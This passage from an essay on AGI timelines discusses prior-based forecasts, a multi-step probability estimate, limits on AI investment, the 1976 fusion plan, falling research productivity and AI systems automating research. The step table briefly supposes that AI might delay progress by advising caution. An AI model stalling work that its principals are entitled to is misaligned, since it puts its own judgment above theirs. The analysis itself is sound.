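This is the best version of the forty-year argument, and it changes the probabilities greatly. If we divide effort into very small units, Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance of AGI in the next forty years at 4% growth and 98% at 10% growth. A more sceptical starting point lowers these probabilities less than one might expect. If one trial is the average annual effort between 1956 and 2026, there have been 70 trials so far, and at 4% growth there will be about 277 in the next forty years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in that period is 277/646, or 43%. At 10% growth it is 91%.

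These figures depend on a researcher in 2060 having the same chance per year of finding AGI as a researcher had in 1960. That assumption would be reasonable if research were like testing chemicals at random, where the thousandth test is as likely to succeed as the first. It is much less reasonable if people make the easy discoveries first.

Davidson therefore counts percentage increases. For him, a trial is a 1% increase in all the research effort so far, so each trial takes more work than the one before. He justifies this with a standard economic model of research:

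dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new research. If φ is negative, for example, discoveries make further discoveries harder. If φ is below 1, solving the equation gives *A* proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where *R* is the total research effort so far, so a 1% increase in *R* always produces the same percentage increase in *A*. Davidson also assumes that each 1% increase in *A* has the same chance of producing AGI, so each 1% increase in *R* does too.

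When effort grows at a steady rate, this method gives the same number of trials every year. Davidson sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the historical average for American research, gets the same probability as it would if each calendar year were a trial. A faster-growing field gets more trials a year. The table compares the three ways of counting for the forty years from 2026, each starting from a 1/300 chance for a year of typical effort.

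| What counts as a trial | Effort grows 4% a year | Effort grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 10% | 10% |
| A fixed amount of effort | 43% | 91% |
| A 1% increase in all effort so far | 9% | 17% |

The same history and the same initial scepticism give probabilities anywhere from 9% to 91%. Davidson's percentage scale seems better than counting fixed amounts, because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI requires, and the scale spreads the probability over many orders of magnitude. But it also implies that a field going from ten researcher-years to twenty gets as many chances at AGI as one going from a million to two million, which hardly anyone would believe.

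Davidson also tried treating each 1% increase in the training compute of the largest AI model as a trial. To set the chance per trial, he needed to know how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a certain level of image recognition by a factor of 44 in seven years. Total research effort had roughly doubled over that time, so he estimated that one doubling of research was equivalent to about five doublings of computation. With a starting point of 1/300, this gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion, a thousand times as much.

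For his overall estimate, Davidson initially gives equal weight to calendar years, research effort and training compute, and sets aside 10% for the possibility that AGI can never exist. He then reduces the weight of the assumptions that had made AGI by 2020 most likely. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% from more cautious to more aggressive settings. For 2100, his central estimate is about 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. His definition of AGI also requires it to cost no more than a person doing the same work.

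### First trials and partial progress

The "first trial" is hard to identify. Nobody at Dartmouth built a candidate AGI and tested it, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 describes an experiment that never took place. Davidson reasonably replies that readers who find the idea of a first trial meaningless can instead judge what the probability implies over longer periods. With one virtual success, 1/300 means a 25% chance of AGI in the field's first hundred years and a 50% chance in its first 299.

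A more serious problem is that Davidson's method ignores partial progress. He deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems can do, so the method counts 2025 as one more year of failure, just like 1975. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to his report, notes that this evidence could be very informative.

Knowing how many of the required breakthroughs have already arrived can change the forecast considerably. Suppose AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of arriving in the hundred years after 1956. The chance of getting both in that century is 25%, the same as in Davidson's central case. If all we know in 2026 is that they have not both arrived, the chance of AGI in the next forty years is about 13%. It rises to 19% if we know that exactly one has arrived, and falls below 4% if we know that neither has.

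Davidson tested models with many more parts and found that they usually changed his answer by less than a factor of two. With a hundred parts instead of one, for example, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%. However, he always left open how many parts were still missing, and much of the disagreement over how close AGI is concerns that number.

Davidson acknowledges that ignoring the state of the technology makes his near-term figures too high. In 2021, one could reasonably have ruled out AGI for the next few years by looking at the systems of the time. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. For anyone who thinks it had not, 4.6% is now the relevant figure, although it ignores how much AI improved in those years.

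A failed attempt can also raise the chance that the next one succeeds. If you know your keys are in one of ten drawers, each empty drawer makes it more likely that they are in the next one. Davidson describes a forecast of this kind that, like Cotra's, rests on biological estimates of training compute. Running a human brain for two weeks would take about 10^21 operations, and repeating all of evolution would take about 10^41. He sets aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than evolution did, and spreads the other 80% evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude between those two estimates, or 4% each.

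By 2020 the largest model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had covered about 2.7 of these orders of magnitude without producing AGI, which leaves 89% of the original probability. Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. A $100 million training run would then cover another 3.3 orders of magnitude, which account for about 13 percentage points of the original probability, so the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 13/89, or 15%. A $100 billion run would raise it to 29%.

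Whether the last seventy years should make us more or less hopeful therefore depends on whether we think we know the most computation AGI could need. Someone confident that it needs no more than evolution used should become more hopeful as developers work through the range without success. If we have no such limit in mind, Laplace's rule implies that continued failure should make us less hopeful.

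### Multiplying the necessary steps

A forecaster can use knowledge of the technology by listing everything that has to happen before AGI arrives, estimating the probability of each step, and multiplying the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics.

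They define "transformative AGI" strictly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed at scale. Each probability in their list is conditional on the success of the steps above it.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
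| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% |

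The product is 0.4%. According to Epoch AI's guide, Davidson's method gives a 10% chance of AGI by around 2044, so two careful estimates for almost the same year differ by a factor of about 25. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since Davidson's AGI does not have to do physical work.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of all ten happening is only 11%. That low figure would not be a flaw if every step were necessary and the estimates were right, because all ten steps together are less likely than any one of them. Forecasters call it the "multiple-stage fallacy" when someone splits an event into many steps and underestimates the chance of each one, or overlooks ways round them.

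The chance that two things both happen is always the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, so the probabilities can be multiplied even when the steps are correlated. The danger is that people do not adjust the second estimate enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did make adjustments, assuming, for example, that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does.

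Their estimate for war seems to need a further adjustment. They give it a 30% chance of derailing AGI, largely because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. But the earlier steps in their list already include a massive expansion of chip production. If that has happened, many of the new factories would probably be elsewhere, so losing Taiwan's would do less damage. Regulation raises a similar problem. Strict rules would probably have slowed the algorithms and the chips too, so if those steps have succeeded on time, strict rules are less likely to be in force.

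Some of the steps may also be avoidable. An AI that learned a profession as slowly as a person would need years of training, but its owners could then copy it a million times. The robots are unnecessary if the question is only about cognitive work. Removing both steps raises the product from 0.4% to 1.7%.

The running-cost step has the lowest probability, and it depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put that at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, while Davidson uses 10^15, which is 100,000 to a million times lower. Someone who accepted Davidson's figure would find the step much easier, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also allow for AGI needing far more or far less computation than the brain. Raising the step's probability from 16% to 80% and removing the other two steps would bring the product to about 8%, twenty times their answer.

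Factors can also compensate for one another. If an exam has five parts and the marks on each are unrelated, about half the candidates will have an above-average total, but only one in 32 will be above average on every part. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some of this by combining software and hardware in the running-cost step, but most of the steps on their list must each succeed separately.

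The list is also one-sided, because its last five steps cover events that could delay AGI and none that could bring it forward. A race between governments might speed up the work, or an expensive early AGI might help design cheaper chips. On the paper's figures, the first five steps have only a 1% chance of all succeeding by 2043, so at least one would almost certainly be late. If events that speed up progress had even a 3% chance of making up the delay, the total probability of AGI by 2043 would rise from 0.4% to about 3.4%.

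Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also offer their forecasting records as evidence of good judgement. Sanders had won a top prize in a large technology forecasting tournament. Allyn-Feuer predicted in 2016 that cars able to drive without human help in some areas would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021, and he counts this prediction as a success. That is generous, because Waymo's driverless taxis were already carrying the public in Phoenix by then.

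These objections show that 0.4% is much too precise, since a few reasonable changes multiply it by ten or twenty. None of them shows that the true probability is high, and someone could accept several of them and still estimate less than 10%.

We also can't get a forty-year forecast by extending the twenty-year one. Treating 0.4% over twenty years as a constant hazard rate would give 0.8% over forty, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect transformative AGI to be substantially more likely after 2043. Many of their steps are hard because of the deadline, and another twenty years would give companies more time to build factories and researchers more time to improve robots. A forty-year version would need ten new estimates. Few people can reliably tell a 90% chance from a 95% chance, especially for something that has never happened, but ten estimates of 90% multiply to 35% and ten of 95% multiply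 to 60%.

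## How long investment in AI can keep growing

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 46% chance that the production of chips and electricity would grow massively by 2043. Technology companies are now paying for growth of that kind. In the spring of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. By October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined forecasts at $720–740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

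These totals are only a rough guide to spending on AI. Amazon's includes warehouses, for example, and many other companies also invest in AI. Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Even short-term forecasts of this spending have been poor. According to The Next Web (2026), in January Wall Street expected about $485 billion for 2026, and by July it expected about $730 billion.

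### More money and cheaper computation

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year. The two factors multiply:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This is close to the measured fivefold growth, although the periods differ. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from higher spending and one quarter from cheaper computation.

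The supply of computation is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49, the yearly growth factor for computing power per dollar, implies that spending on chips is growing by about 68% a year, similar to the growth in capital spending.

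Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply only while the largest runs use a growing share of that supply. At present rates, that share doubles every year. If the largest run now used 1% of the world's AI computation, the largest run would need all of it within seven years. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to have a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

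Developers have also been training each model for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months probably make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects training runs for leading models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

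### The ceiling

Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, is roughly $120 trillion. The four companies' $730 billion is about 0.6% of it. If their spending grows at a rate *g* and the world economy at a rate *e*, then

years to reach a share S = ln(S ÷ 0.6%) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + e))

The table assumes that the economy grows by 3% a year and ignores inflation.

| Growth in spending | Years to 2% of world product | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
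|---|---|---|---|
| 77% a year | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 40% a year | 3.9 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 20% a year | 7.8 | 13.8 | 18.3 |

If spending grows 77% a year from $730 billion, it reaches a tenth of world product in about five years and exceeds all of it in just over nine. Starting from Epoch AI's figure of $1 trillion means spending reaches a tenth only about six months sooner.

A tenth of world product is a generous ceiling for annual investment in AI. The world invests about a quarter of its output in houses, roads, factories and everything else it builds, so AI would take two-fifths of all investment at that level. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares a much smaller expansion, costing trillions of dollars in total, to the building of the railways in the industrial revolution.

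If spending grows by 77% a year for five years and then only as fast as the economy, the computation that companies can buy each year will keep growing by an amount that depends on how quickly chips improve. The second row below uses the rate that 80,000 Hours assumes for future chips, and the third uses the rate that Coyle and Hampton measured for GPUs from 2015 to 2022.

| Yearly improvement in computation per dollar | Growth in computation, first 5 years | Growth, next 35 years | Growth over all 40 years |
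|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 130 times | 3.2 million times | 410 million times |
| 30% | 65 times | 27,000 times | 1.8 million times |
| 21% | 44 times | 2,000 times | 88,000 times |
| None | 17 times | 2.8 times | 49 times |

Higher spending alone therefore buys about 50 times more computation over forty years. About a third of that increase, or nearly three-quarters of the doublings, comes in the first five years. Almost all the remaining growth in computation comes from better hardware. Anyone who extrapolates from today's investment boom to the 2050s is relying on chips improving for decades after the boom ends.

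AI could raise the ceiling on investment by making the whole economy grow faster. But if world growth rose from 3% to 10% a year for the last 35 of the forty years, companies would by the end buy only ten times as much computation as they would have at 3%. It would also be circular to assume that AI transforms the economy in order to show that there will be enough money to build transformative AI.

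### Finance, chips and electricity

Financing is already becoming a limit on investment. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of the four companies and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in 2028.

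In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than its operations brought in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over. Investors were unhappy, and the companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results.

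A company can spend more than its cash flow for years if lenders and shareholders agree. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could invest as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027. Alphabet and Meta have also stopped buying back their own shares. They spent over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish report on the companies' accounts.

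These sources of money are large, but they do not grow by 70% a year. The companies remain profitable, so they could keep investing all their operating cash flow without borrowing. If that cash flow continued to grow by 23% a year, spending would take about sixteen years instead of five to reach a tenth of world economic output. To increase spending faster than that for long, the companies need AI to earn much more. 80,000 Hours puts the annualised revenue from leading AI models at over $100 billion, about a tenth of what Epoch AI says the world invests in AI each year.

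Chip production is likely to become a tighter limit around 2029. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes all the leading AI chips. Its AI business grew quickly partly because it switched over advanced production lines that had mostly made mobile phone chips. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now use about half of this advanced capacity, so once their production doubles again, TSMC will have to build new factories to make many more. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

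80,000 Hours thinks ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, the computation available for AI would then grow by about 50% a year, compared with 150% for recent chip sales. Growth that recently took two years would take about four and a half. But TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years, so it could expand much faster if AI brought in trillions of dollars and customers paid in advance.

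Electricity may become scarce at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's power use. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. The biggest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 GPUs, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have more than twice as much by January 2028.

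If chip sales stay at their current level, 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. Another tenfold expansion by 2030 would need 40% or more. Developers could afford to pay two or three times the current price, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI. But even at higher prices, power stations take time to build, and regulators or a shortage of skilled workers could delay construction.

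Neither chips nor electricity permanently limits growth. Chip production that grows by 20% a year still increases nearly fortyfold in twenty years. Shortages are more likely to spread the growth of the next few years over a decade or two. That delay matters greatly for a forecast of AGI by 2035, but much less for a forecast of AGI by 2066. 80,000 Hours, which focuses on the shorter period, concludes that AGI will probably either arrive by around 2030 or take considerably longer.

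### The 1976 fusion plan

Fusion shows what can happen to a forecast when the expected funding does not come through. A fusion reactor would produce electricity by joining light atoms, the process that powers the Sun. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five programmes, called "Logics", for building a demonstration power plant. The planners estimated when the plant would operate depending on how much the government chose to spend.

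| Programme | Demonstration plant operates | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | Possibly never | Not given | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | About 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III. Aggressive | About 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV. Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

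Spending more each year lowered the project's total cost, up to a point. In the slowest funded programme, operations, which included keeping laboratories running each year, made up more than 60% of the cost. A faster schedule saved some of this money, but moving the target date from 1993 to 1990 would have added $5.4 billion, because the government would have had to build more machines at once and pay for faster construction.

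Congress did not fund any of the faster programmes for long. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) reports that a 1980 law set 2000 as the goal for demonstrating fusion power, but that the rapid growth in funding ended in the early 1980s. Logic III, an aggressive plan, required $835 million in 1987, measured in 1978 dollars. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that year's actual budget at $341 million in 1987 dollars, which were worth less than two-thirds as much as 1978 dollars. The programme was therefore getting about a quarter of what the plan required.

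Budgets later fell further. In 1995 a panel of presidential advisers asked for at least $320 million a year, but a Senate committee replied that the money was not available, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). For 1996 Congress provided 40% less than the energy department had requested and told the department to emphasise science. The 2000 budget was $250 million (AIP, 1999), and Rowberg described the programme as being as small as at any time since the early 1970s.

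By 2016, forty years after the forecast, no demonstration fusion plant was operating, although all four programmes with a completion date would have finished well before then. But funding had fallen far behind the 1976 estimate by 1990. In *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, published that year, the heads of American fusion laboratories calculated that the estimate came to about $36 billion in 1990 dollars, counting from the start of the programme. The country had spent about $11 billion.

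With more international collaboration, they thought another $18 billion would be enough. They wanted about $600 million a year, which would have paid for a plant by 2020. At $300 million a year, closer to the mid-1990s budget, it would take until 2050 to provide the same $18 billion. Even that date is optimistic, since a slower programme has to pay its running costs for longer.

AI forecasters can state their windows in the same way. Suppose someone thinks that AGI needs a thousand times today's training compute. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, developers would reach that amount in a little over four years. If training compute grew by only 50% a year, they would need about seventeen years. If spending grew only as fast as the economy and chips improved by 21% a year, they would need about thirty-two. A forecaster who is right about how much compute AGI needs could therefore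 still be wrong about the date by almost three decades.

### Whether more money would have been enough

The fusion planners may have been wrong about the physics. They worked for the office that would have received the money, and nobody funded their plan, so their forecast was never tested. They also warned that the dates depended on how optimistic the forecaster was, and that a faster programme could be riskier if it built each machine before learning enough from the last.

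The planners' technical targets show how much they did not know. A reactor needed a temperature of about 10 kiloelectronvolts, while ions in the 1976 experiments typically reached only 0.5 to 1.5. Theorists predicted that heat would behave quite differently above 1 or 2 kiloelectronvolts, and researchers had only just built a machine to explore that range. Even within Logic III, the date depended on which design worked. A tokamak, which holds hot gas in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field, could lead to a plant in 1998. If that failed, the planners expected a different magnetic design to take until 2004 or 2007.

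Soon afterwards, federal auditors advised Congress to keep funding fusion as an option but not to rely on it for energy in the near or medium term (GAO, 1979). The planners estimated that the United States accounted for only about a third of fusion research worldwide, so the American budget is an incomplete measure of the effort. Europe and Japan were also building large machines, and they did not produce a power plant either.

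Spending on fusion did produce progress. The laboratory heads reported in 1990 that the ratio of fusion power produced to heating power supplied had improved more than ten-thousandfold in fifteen years. But a plant also needs materials that can survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to produce its own fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) lists both among the remaining problems, although private companies raised nearly $9 billion for fusion between 2021 and 2025. A well-funded programme would probably have found these problems sooner, but nobody can say how soon it would have solved them.

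The fusion plan is thus good evidence that too little money can delay a technology, but weak evidence that enough money guarantees one. AI developers have an advantage because they can sell systems that fall well short of AGI and use the revenue to build the next ones. A fusion company cannot sell a reactor that consumes more electricity than it produces. But sales of useful AI products do not show that more spending will solve the remaining problems, especially if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had.

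### What the money buys

Developers can spend additional money on a larger training run or on experiments. A budget that pays for one large run could instead pay for a thousand runs at a thousandth of the size, each testing a different change to the method. 80,000 Hours argues that algorithms improve partly because researchers have more computation to run these tests, and that with enough of it they could search automatically for better algorithms. If so, a shortage of chips would slow progress in two ways, by limiting the size of models and the number of experiments.

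Money can also pay for several approaches at once. If ten independent approaches each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Spending ten times as much on one approach may help far less if that approach cannot work. The fusion planners allowed for this in Logic III, which included about six small tests of rival designs by 1982 and larger experiments for the most promising.

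Even so, the first fusion experiment to release more energy than was delivered to its target used lasers, not the magnetic confinement that researchers had planned on. The National Ignition Facility in California, which the government funded mainly for nuclear weapons research, achieved this in 2022. In AI, one shared weakness could stop ten companies that are training similar language models, so they do not count as ten independent attempts. Some of the money now going into AI would therefore add more to the chance of success within forty years if developers spent it on methods that look less promising today.

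Some work has to happen in sequence, however much money is available. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and a training run can take most of another year. If developers had to finish each generation of models before starting to build for the next, forty years would allow about fourteen generations. In practice they overlap these stages, but they still have to find one generation's flaws before they can fix them in a later one.

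## What more researchers buy

AI companies spend part of their money on hiring researchers. How much progress this buys depends on research productivity, the rate of improvement a field gets per researcher. If research productivity stayed constant, a workforce of fixed size would produce the same percentage improvement every year, and a workforce twice as large would produce twice as much. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity has fallen sharply. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

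### How far research productivity has fallen

Bloom and colleagues use this definition:

research productivity = yearly growth of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of a graduate. A laboratory that spends $10 million when graduates earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. The estimate for chips adds up spending at about forty companies. Chip density grew by about 35% a year throughout, so research productivity fell by the same factor as effort rose, halving about every ten years. Other ways of adding up spending across the industry put the fall between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

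An earlier version of the paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives detailed results for other fields. In the table, research effort means seed research for the crops and published clinical trials for the diseases. For the whole economy, the measure of progress is total factor productivity, or output relative to the labour and capital used.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
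|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 times | 18 times |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 52 times |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | 23 times | 19 times |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | 11 times | 4 times |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | 6 times | 12 times |
| Cancer, years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 14 times | 5 times |
| Heart disease, years of life saved | 1968–2011 | 24 times | 25 times |
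| American economy | Since the 1930s | 23 times | 41 times |

Life expectancy tends to rise by a similar number of years each decade rather than by a similar percentage, so Bloom and colleagues used a separate measure of progress for medicine, the years of life saved by falling death rates. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that figure had fallen to just over one. It had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder to find.

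Some of these results depend heavily on what counts as research. If we include work on herbicides and pesticides, research productivity fell 12-fold for corn rather than 52-fold, and rose for cotton. If all cancer publications count instead of only trials, the fall for cancer almost disappears.

### Whether ideas are really getting harder to find

Most of the criticism is about the use of percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark, and the OECD considers the choice of metric central to the dispute. A team that adds two bushels an acre to corn yields every year achieves 4% growth when the yield is 50 bushels and 1.3% when it is 150, although its work is no worse. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

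This objection matters for chips, where the number of transistors rose more than a millionfold. Each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971, even though the percentage gain per researcher is much smaller. The objection makes little difference for corn. Yields only about doubled, so research productivity fell more than twentyfold even when we measure gains in bushels instead of percentages.

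Estimates of research progress also depend on the unit measured. According to the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, a corn plant in Iowa yielded about as much in 2020 as in 1963, but yields per acre rose because farmers now fit more than twice as many plants on each acre. Almost sixty years of research would appear to have achieved nothing if progress were measured per plant.

Another possibility is that research gets harder within each product line while people keep inventing new ones. Bloom and colleagues checked this by measuring research productivity across the whole economy, and found that it has halved about every 13 years. They acknowledge that research on entirely new products could be as productive as ever if the number of people doing it has not grown, though they think this unlikely. A forecaster who expects AGI to come from a new approach, rather than from better versions of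 today's models, might hope that research on new approaches is similarly productive.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues' finding does not depend much on how they converted research spending into a number of researchers. When they tried two other wage series in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), research productivity for chips still fell by almost 6% a year, instead of about 7%. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up that extends the result beyond the United States.

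### The idea-production equation

Economists describe falling research productivity with an equation for the production of ideas:

growth of A per year = c × S^a ÷ A^b

Here *A* is the level the technology has reached, *S* is the number of researchers, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures the returns to parallel work, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder as the technology advances. Davidson's equation for research effort is the same, but with *a* set to 1 and both sides multiplied by *A*.

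For progress to stay steady, S^a and A^b must grow at the same rate. This means that

a × growth of S = b × growth of A

growth of A = (a ÷ b) × growth of S

If *b* is above zero, steady progress requires a growing workforce. A workforce of fixed size still makes progress, but more and more slowly.

With *a* set to 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate that *b* is about 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the American economy and 7 for corn seed. Progress in chips therefore makes further progress harder by less than in almost anything else they measured. Research productivity in chips still fell faster than in the economy as a whole, because the industry added researchers so quickly. A steep fall in research productivity may therefore simply mean that a field was worth a lot of investment.

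Suppose the number of researchers has been growing by 4% a year and progress has been steady. If that growth continues for forty years, there will be about five times as many researchers, and *A* will have risen by a factor of about 5^(1/b). If the number of researchers stays constant instead, A^b will rise each year by 4% of its starting value. After forty years it will be 2.6 times as large, so *A* will have risen by a factor of 2.6^(1/b).

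| Value of b | Growth of A at the start | Rise in A if researchers grow 4% a year | Rise in A if none are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (chips) | 20% a year | 3,000 times | 120 times |
| 1 | 4% a year | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 3.4 (American economy) | 1.2% a year | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

For any value of *b*, the field without new researchers makes about 60% as many doublings as the growing one. By the end of the forty years, the field without new researchers is advancing at less than two-fifths of its original rate. If the workforce doubled once and then grew at the usual 4%, the field would be about 15 years ahead of where it would otherwise be after forty years.

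These figures depend on knowing *a* and *b* separately, but we can infer only their ratio from a history of steady growth. If *a* were 0.5 and *b* were 0.1, the chip industry's past would look the same. But with no new researchers, *A* would then grow by a factor of about 360, rather than 120, in forty years.

### How fast the supply of people can grow

The AI workforce has recently grown far faster than 4% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold each year from 2023 to 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these people do research. Such growth cannot last long. A company with 5,000 employees that doubled every year would have about 5 million after ten years and about 5 billion after twenty, which is roughly the world's working-age population.

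Research as a whole grows much more slowly. According to the appendix by Bloom and colleagues, the number of researchers in the OECD countries, China and Russia combined rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or about 3% a year. The United Nations expects the world's population to grow by only about a fifth over the next forty years. For the number of researchers to grow fivefold in that time, the share of people doing research would have to roughly quadruple.

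AI research can grow faster than research as a whole by recruiting people from other fields, and a good physicist or programmer can retrain in a year or two. Once those recruits run out, the field has to wait for new people to grow up. Someone who finishes a doctorate at 28 in 2054 is a baby in 2026, so nearly everyone who could join AI research in the first 28 years of the forty-year window has already been born. The wait may be getting longer. A 2009 study by the economist Benjamin Jones, cited by Bloom and colleagues, found that over time inventors were getting older when they first patented and working in larger teams.

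### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could remove this limit, because a company can copy a trained model in minutes. The main evidence that these systems are starting to do research comes from the companies that build them.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company had set its September goal only the previous autumn. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing while several agents work on separate pieces. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

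In an automation index published the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so people need evidence from inside the companies. That is a fair point, but it leaves outsiders relying on companies that benefit from seeming to be ahead.

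Both companies are mainly measuring how much work AI does, which is an input. The effect on progress may be much smaller, because the remaining work sets the pace. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. It called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, then

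overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If AI did 26% of the work instantly, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The limit is five times as fast at 80% and a hundred times at 99%. A small amount of work that only people can do therefore matters more as AI takes over the rest.

### Whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress

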